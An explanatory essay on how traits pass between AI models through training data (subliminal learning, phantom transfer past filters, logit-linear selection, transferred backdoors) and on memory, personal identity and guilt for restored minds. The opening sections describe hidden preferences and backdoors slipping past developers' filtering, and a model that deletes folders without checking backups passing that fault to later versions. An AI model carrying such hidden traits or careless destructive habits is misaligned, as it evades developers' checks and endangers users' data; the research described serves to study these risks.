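Cloud and colleagues attributed subliminal learning to the teacher and student having started as the same model. In a simplified version of their argument, both start with weights θ₀, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait, making its weights θ₀ + Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) measures how sensitive each output is to each weight.

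Training moves the student's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs. If η sets the size of the step, the first step is

ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ.

Multiplying the step by Δ shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

Δ · ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η‖J(x)Δ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student in the opposite direction from the teacher. This is true whether x is a question about cats or a list of numbers, and whether Δ made the teacher fond of cats, careful about backups or careless about them. The result therefore applies equally to lessons and faults. But it doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait, because the step could be tiny or could copy some other part of Δ.

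This argument doesn't apply if the student starts from different weights, because adding Δ to them may not produce the teacher's trait. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some. They used Pythia models, most of them with only 160 million weights, and trained the teachers to prefer a particular animal. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students.

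| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| They were the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, but text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Text in the same order, but different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor order of text | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

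Transfer through numbers does not require a shared model, but it is much stronger with one. In Pythia, the largest effects between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language.

Tang and colleagues also looked for where the preference was hidden. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, the random lists kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect, so the preference lay largely in which numbers the teacher favored, and their order mattered less. In the larger OLMo models, the random lists kept only 5 to 36 per cent.

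Sharing a model with the teacher mattered less when the student wrote text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers commonly use teachers' probabilities to train smaller models from larger ones, so this result may matter more in practice than the one from lists of numbers.

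### What a later version takes from an older one

Developers use existing models to write training text, filter it and judge answers, and each use can let an older model affect a later version.

The most direct way is imitation. Suppose a developer trains a new model on conversations with ChatGPT, and some of the replies include the statement "I am ChatGPT". The new model may learn to call itself ChatGPT too, because it is trained to reproduce the replies whether or not they are true of it. This doesn't make the new model ChatGPT or give it access to ChatGPT users' past conversations.

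A later model can inherit an older model's mistakes in the same way. If the older model regularly deletes folders without checking for backups, and a developer trains a later version on its work, the later version learns to do the same. To turn the mistake into a lesson, somebody has to notice it and train the later version on a better response.

Filtering removes mistakes that the developer can recognise, but some traits may get through. Feng and colleagues describe experiments on *phantom transfer*, in which a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests. Software and a second model remove any answers that refer to the country. The second model is told what to look for and to flag even subtle hints. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference. Later investigators found that the filtering had been incomplete, because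 the answers contained faint clues that people and models could often identify. A developer who didn't know about an older model's fault would be less likely to remove it.

An older model can also pass on a preference without writing anything. In *logit-linear selection*, researchers start with existing pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and use a model to choose which pairs a student will learn from. They score each pair by how much more the model favors the better answer when given a system prompt such as "You really love owls". If the model is twice as likely to give the better answer as the worse one without the prompt, and six times as likely with it, the score is ln 6 − ln 2, or about 1.1. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can make the student favor owls too, though this doesn't work with every set of answers. A model that judges training examples might likewise pass on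 a flaw in its judgment.

Most of this research concerns simple preferences, such as a favorite animal. Feng and colleagues say it is still unclear which more complex behaviors can pass this way. They take some of their harder cases from a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues, whose title reports the transfer of learned capabilities and *backdoors*, hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. There isn't yet enough evidence to say whether useful lessons or faults pass more easily.

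Whichever trait passes to the later version, that version may have no record of where it came from. A student model that likes cats can't trace the preference to the numbers it was trained on, and a person reading those numbers won't find any mention of cats. If an older model had learned caution from a serious accident, a later version might be cautious in the same way without containing any information about the accident.

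Kansal and colleagues' add-ons don't carry over to a different model, so a developer would have to train new ones, perhaps from the same practice examples. The researchers also ran their procedure from the beginning on Qwen3.8-27B, a later version of their main model. Before receiving any lessons, it answered 59.4 per cent of the GAIA questions, more than the older model did with its lessons. It solved 55.1 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks, while the older model with lessons averaged 65.5 per cent. A later version can therefore do better than an older one without inheriting its lessons, but can also fail at tasks the older one had learned to do.

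## Whose memory and whose mistake it is

An AI model can receive a lesson through its context or its weights without gaining any memory of the original mistake. Suppose a company went further with Shriya and copied everything her predecessor experienced between March and August into her restored self. She would seem to recall the door of the plane, the wind, and the ground coming up too soon. She might be remembering her own mistake, or she might only seem to remember it because another woman made it and the company copied the experience into her mind.

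### What it takes to remember

The best-known account of remembering comes from C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher's 1966 paper *Remembering*. As Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set it out, a person remembers an event only if

1. she now represents it, within certain limits of accuracy;
2. she observed it at the time (or, if it was something private such as an itch, it was hers); and
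3. her experience of it produced a state in her, or a chain of states, that helps to produce what she now represents.

The first condition excludes a Shriya who describes jumping from a balloon when her predecessor jumped from a plane. The second is why Langland-Hassan can't remember the Battle of Waterloo, as he points out in *Propping up the Causal Theory*. The third excludes lucky inventions. In *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, Michaelian and Robins (2018) imagine a man, Roger, who sees a magic show, loses all memory of his past in an accident, and starts making up stories about it. One story happens to match the show in every detail. Roger was there and the story is accurate, but the show had no part in producing it, so he isn't remembering.

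Martin and Deutscher saw that the third condition still admitted cases that are not remembering. In one of their examples, Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, and Gray tells him the story back. Kent's experience helped cause what he can now say, because without it Gray would have had nothing to tell. But when Kent says it, he is not drawing on anything the first accident left in him. Martin and Deutscher therefore required that the state left by the experience be active when a prompt brings on the recollection. They also required this state, the *memory trace*, to be a "structural analogue" of the event, with at least as many features as there are details the person can give.

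The restored Shriya who reads her predecessor's file about Ines is in Kent's position. She has relearned what happened in June, but she doesn't remember it. A prompt is different because it draws on memory that is already there. Sutton and Windhorst quote a couple trying to recall a show from their honeymoon about 50 years earlier. One knows that John Hanson was in it, the other comes up with *Desert Song*, and the first recognises the title at once. Alaleh could help Shriya remember a holiday they took in February in this way, but not the summer, because Shriya has no fragments of it.

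If the company copies the predecessor's traces, they are held for a while in its storage, outside any body. Martin and Deutscher thought this need not matter. They imagined creatures who receive a metal box at birth and can remember only while connected to it. These creatures remember with the box as people do with their brains, without consulting it. The opposite case is a student who burns chemistry formulas into his palm with a hot needle and feels the scars during the examination. The causal chain never leaves his body, yet he remembers only what he wrote on his palm, not what he read in the book.

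So a copied memory of the jump could meet the first and third conditions. The second is harder to meet because it requires that *she* observed the jump, and the account leaves open whether a restored self counts as the person who did.

### Remembering as reconstruction

Psychologists have long agreed that people rebuild an event when they recall it, partly from general knowledge and pieces of other experiences. Michaelian and Robins explain how this threatens the causal account. Many experiences can shape a single trace, and a recollection can draw on many traces. Much, little or none of a recollection may therefore come from the event itself, and the same mental process may be at work in every case. Kourken Michaelian concluded that no causal link is necessary. On his *simulation theory*, to remember a past event is to imagine it using a system that tends to produce accurate results. He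 also relies on evidence that people use one system both to recall the past and to imagine the future.

His conclusion doesn't follow from the similarity of the process alone, since the same press can print both genuine and forged banknotes. Critics also doubt that the theory can distinguish remembering from confabulation, the sincere invention of memories. Openshaw, in *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition*, suggests that the two sides are partly talking about different things, with simulation theories describing the process of remembering and causal theories explaining which event a memory refers to.

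On the simulation theory, Shriya might not need the company to remember the jump. If Alaleh describes it well and Shriya's imagination is working properly, Shriya may picture it accurately, and Michaelian would have little reason to deny that she remembers it. Langland-Hassan reports that Michaelian once struggled to separate remembering from relearning and now thinks there is no distinction between them. But building a memory from Alaleh's description would still not count as memory transfer.

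Avoiding a mistake can depend more on whether a memory is accurate than on where it came from. Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness who sees a crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone she trusts tells her the car was green, and in time she remembers it that way. Her original memory had the proper causal history but was wrong. A perfect copy of Shriya's memory of her jump would likewise include her mistaken impression, for most of the fall, that she was still high enough. A company that wanted to keep her alive might do better to correct that impression.

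Shared traces also make the copying harder. Langland-Hassan compares them to stage props that a theater uses in many scenes. If Shriya's fifty safe jumps and the fatal one altered many of the same connections in her mind, the company can't copy her memories of August separately. The trace alone also wouldn't determine which jump she is recalling. Langland-Hassan thinks the causal theory can still work if it includes more than the trace, such as what the person intends to remember.

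### Butler's circle

Both theories require a remembered event to be part of the rememberer's own past, so neither can establish whether the jump is part of Shriya's past without a separate account of who she is.

In the 1690s John Locke proposed that memory determines personal identity, so that a person today is the same as a person in the past if her consciousness extends back to what that person did. Joseph Butler objected that this is circular because memory presupposes personal identity, and most of Locke's sympathisers have accepted the criticism, according to *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009).

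1. The restored Shriya is the woman who jumped if she remembers jumping.
2. Merely seeming to remember isn't enough, since people sincerely "remember" all sorts of things they never did.
3. She really remembers jumping only if she is the woman who jumped.

You would already need to know the answer to apply the test. Dropping the second step doesn't help, because a memory theory is plausible only if it can separate genuine memory from delusion, as Schechtman (2024) explains in *Personal identity and mental time travel*.

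In 1970, Sydney Shoemaker proposed the idea of *quasi-memory*, an apparent memory caused in the right way by an experience that someone had, not necessarily oneself. Ordinary memories are then quasi-memories of one's own experiences. A theory can define personal identity by quasi-memory without assuming it, because the definition of quasi-memory doesn't specify whose experience it was. The philosopher Rebecca Roache points out a limitation in *A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006), which is that you can't infer from a quasi-memory of doing something that you did it, only that somebody did.

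*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the standard example of quasi-memory. Jane (not the heroine of *The Redaction Machine*) agrees to have copies of some of Paul's memory traces placed in her brain. When she wakes, she seems to remember walking across a marble-paved square, hearing pigeons and gulls, and seeing a white church across green water, with a thundercloud behind it. If Paul saw these things in Venice and Jane has never been there, she quasi-remembers his visit.

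Parfit presents quasi-memory as memory without the belief that the experience was one's own. John McDowell, Quassim Cassam and David Wiggins deny that this escapes Butler's objection, because they think quasi-memory depends on ordinary memory and so can't replace it. Roache accepts their argument against quasi-memory as Parfit introduces it, but argues that Parfit's main conclusion, that identity isn't what matters in survival, needs only a weaker and more plausible version.

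The restored Shriya can accept the weaker version without losing much. If the company copied the traces properly, she at least quasi-remembers the jump and can say that somebody opened the parachute too late, though it remains open whether she was that person.

### What a memory loses outside its life

Marya Schechtman raised a different objection in 1990, drawing on the philosopher Edward Casey's memory of going to the cinema with his family. In a similar case, Jane receives a copy of Paul's memory of a dinner with his wife. If Jane seems to recall dining with *her* wife, she has a delusion, because she never married the woman. If she recalls dining with a stranger, the memory has lost something that made it Paul's, because its content depended on the rest of his life, which Jane didn't receive.

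Sven Bernecker calls this view *constitutive holism* in *Further thoughts on memory* and rejects it. He thinks amnesia and multiple personality disorder count against it. If a memory's content depends that heavily on the rest, then when someone loses most of her past, her surviving memories should lose their content too. He also points to imaginary cases of *fission*, in which one person divides into two. Each could quasi-remember the whole earlier life, even though they can't both be the original person. On Bernecker's own view, what a memory is about depends on a person's relations to the world around her as well as on her other thoughts.

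Restoring a whole mind resembles fission in this respect. Suppose the predecessor made a slower mistake in June, and a snapshot in August preserved both the memory and her regret. The restored self would also have the friends, grudges and plans that gave the memory its meaning, so Schechtman's objection would not apply.

Adding the missing months to the March backup looks more like Jane's operation, but how alike they are depends on how much the company adds. Let M be the complete state of Shriya's mind in March and Δ be every change in it up to the last instant before the crash. If the company adds all of Δ to an untouched copy of M, the result, M + Δ, is the predecessor's mind at that instant, just as if the company had restored the whole August mind directly.

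The objection returns if the company adds only part of Δ. Suppose that in May the predecessor met a new instructor who kept telling her that she opened her parachute too late, and that he was the last person she saw before she jumped. If the company adds only the memory of the jump, the restored Shriya remembers a man she doesn't recognize standing by the door. To her predecessor, he was the instructor who had been right all along, and that was most of the lesson. Still, Shriya loses much less than Jane would, because she already knows what her own hands look like, how she feels about heights and who Alaleh is.

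Adding the gap causes a different problem if she has lived for a while since waking. Her state is now M + N, where N is what has changed since she woke. Adding the gap gives M + Δ + N, although nobody has lived through both Δ and N. Suppose, in the simplest model, that Shriya used to make her knitting stitches 2 millimetres too tight. Her predecessor's summer course loosened them by 2 millimetres, and so did the course that she retook in September. After the company adds the gap, her stitches are 2 millimetres too loose. Her memories would also contradict each other, because she would seem to remember a whole summer between falling asleep in March and waking in August.

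### Learning from a mistake and having made it

Learning from a mistake might require feeling that the mistake was one's own. Klein and Nichols, in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a patient, R.B., who accurately remembered scenes from his past but, they say, did not feel that the memories were his. They conclude that one part of the mind supplies a memory's content and another supplies its "mineness". Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, finds their account of R.B.'s experience implausible. One disputed case can't show how common such a separation is, and neither paper tests whether people can learn from memories that feel like someone else's.

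Research on surgeons and telemarketers suggests that a restored mind could learn from its previous version's mistakes even if it doesn't see them as its own, since people seemed to learn better from other people's failures than from their own. Feeling that a mistake is one's own may even make it harder to learn from.

The more important question is whether the lesson is true of the person who receives it. Suppose that Jane also gets Paul's memory of being violently ill after eating mussels in Venice, and that Paul is allergic to them. If Jane then avoids mussels, she is acting on a lesson about Paul's body, not hers. If she gets his memory of stepping into a boat that was lower than it looked, the lesson applies to her as much as to him. A memory of misjudging height is more like the mussels, because it reveals something about the person who made the error. Shriya should heed it because she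 judges height the way her predecessor did. That would be just as true if the predecessor had been her twin, so she can set the alarm on her altimeter without first deciding whether she and her predecessor were one person.

Whether Shriya made the mistake still matters for other things. If her predecessor's late opening had injured another skydiver, he might want an apology. Shriya could sincerely tell him that she is sorry it happened and that she has changed her habits. But whether she can apologise *for* it depends on whether she did it, and improving her jumping doesn't settle that. A person can also have made a mistake that she has forgotten and learned nothing from.

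### The crime in July

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel supposes that the predecessor committed a crime in July. He gives the restored Shriya a possible defense, which can be put in three steps.

1. If someone had started her in a second body just after the March backup, and she had lived her own life from then on, she would not be responsible for what the other Shriya did in July.
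2. The only difference between that case and hers is that someone waited before starting her.
3. Waiting can't make her guilty.

A prosecutor would probably attack the second step. In August there is no other Shriya to hold responsible, and the restored one has taken over her predecessor's home and savings. Schwitzgebel thinks the restored Shriya should perhaps also keep a promise her predecessor made in July to lecture in China. It seems convenient for her to inherit all of this but not responsibility for the crime.

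But if guilt depends on being the only successor, it depends on facts that have nothing to do with her. If a technician had started a second copy in another city in March without anyone knowing, it would be odd for the restored Shriya to be guilty until somebody found the copy and innocent afterwards. Having the property doesn't prove guilt either, since heirs take over houses and debts without having committed the previous owner's crimes.

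The argument covers only crimes committed after the snapshot. If she wakes from a backup made in August, after the crime, she has the intentions that led to it and remembers carrying it out. Starting her earlier in another body wouldn't have separated her from the crime.

A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's essay argues that excusing the restored Shriya would invite abuse. If Shriya doesn't mind being replaced by a restored self, she can commit a crime, have herself replaced, and leave nobody to punish. The reader therefore thinks the restored self must be punished. If the offender made many copies, the court could divide the punishment among them, as long as the total expected punishment exceeded the expected benefit of the crime.

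That last condition depends on how much she cares about her copies. Suppose the crime is worth one year in prison to her, she will certainly be caught, and there will be ten copies. If she cares about each copy as much as she cares about herself, a little over five weeks each is enough to deter her. But if she divides her usual self-concern equally among them, a year served by one copy counts as a tenth of a year to her. Unless the copies also share the gains, each must then serve more than a year to deter her, for a total of more than ten years across all ten.

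A society might want such a rule for deterrence, but that doesn't show that the restored Shriya did anything wrong. Threatening Alaleh might deter Shriya too, but nobody would think that made Alaleh guilty. A court could also remove the incentive in less troubling ways, by taking back the proceeds of the crime or barring people who plan crimes around their backups from buying more.

### Memory and understanding in court

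Locke would have taken Shriya's side. He called "person" a forensic term, one people use to assign praise and blame, and held that a person should answer only for actions she is conscious of having done. He knew that courts punish people for what they did while drunk, even when they say they can't remember it, but he thought this was because courts can't tell real forgetting from pretended forgetting. Shriya's judge could tell, because the date on the backup proves that she can't remember July.

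On a simple reading of Locke, though, the company could make her guilty by giving her memories of July, and Jane would become guilty of any thefts she quasi-remembered from Paul's life. It is hard to believe that an operation could make either woman guilty.

Thomas Reid found a contradiction in Locke's view. He imagined an old general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, which the young officer still remembered. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. As Speaks (2005) explains in *The self, part II*, identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A must be C, but memory isn't.

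Locke's defenders usually answer that a chain of overlapping memories is enough for identity. The general's chain runs back through the officer to the boy. The restored Shriya's chain runs back to March and skips July, but the woman who committed the crime also had a chain back to March. If each of them is the same person as the March Shriya, then by transitivity they are the same person as each other, and the restored Shriya did commit the crime. By the same reasoning, two Shriyas living in two bodies since March would be one person, and both would be guilty of whatever either did. Anyone who rejects that result has to deny that a chain of memories is always enough for identity.

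In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Vernon Madison, who killed a police officer in 1985 and was sentenced to death. After several strokes he had vascular dementia, and he said he could no longer remember the killing. The Constitution forbids executing someone whose mental illness prevents him from rationally understanding why the state wants to execute him. Madison had argued that his memory loss was enough to protect him.

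The court voted five to three to send the case back to Alabama to reconsider whether he understood why he was being punished, but it held that forgetting the crime doesn't by itself prevent an execution. The majority observed that if your mother told you that you were sent home on your first day of school for hitting a classmate, you would understand the story without remembering the day. A prisoner who has forgotten his crime can likewise understand what society means by punishing him. Memory loss matters if it combines with other problems to destroy that understanding, for example when a prisoner soon forgets whatever he is told about the crime. The three dissenters mainly objected that Madison's lawyers had changed their argument after the court took the case.

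Shriya would easily pass the court's test. She can learn what her predecessor did, remember it and understand the reasons for a sentence. But the court was asking whether a man could understand his punishment, and nobody doubted that Madison was the man who fired the gun. In the schoolchild example, too, you were the one who hit the classmate. Shriya can agree with the whole decision and still say that someone else committed the crime she is accused of.

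### What punishment could teach

Punishment usually relies on the offender's memory of what she did. A thief in prison can go over the theft, the excuse she gave herself and the moment when she could have walked away. A restored Shriya who serves a sentence for what happened in July has only a file to go over. The last Jane in *The Redaction Machine* is in the opposite position, because she remembers her violence but has not served her sentence.

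People don't automatically link an unpleasant experience to the right cause. If guards locked Shriya up without explanation, she might come to fear guards, uniforms or waking up in August. She connects her sentence to the theft because someone explains it to her, and they could have explained the theft without locking her up.

The sentence could still show her that the authorities mean what they say and that a backup won't let her escape punishment, which might matter if she was counting on one. But that lesson works only if she thinks the rule is fair or at least expects it to continue. If she is convinced that she is being punished for another woman's crime, she may conclude that her behavior makes no difference.

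How much she has to learn depends on when the cause of the crime arose. If the predecessor stole because somebody began blackmailing her in May, the March Shriya has no fault for prison to correct, and she mainly needs a warning about the blackmailer. If the predecessor stole because she had always thought that insurance companies could afford it, the restored Shriya thinks so too and may well steal, although she hasn't yet. Someone should try to change her mind, and could start by introducing her to a person who lost money in July.

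The stolen money is easier to deal with. If it is still in the account Shriya took over from her predecessor, she can give it back without deciding which of them stole it.
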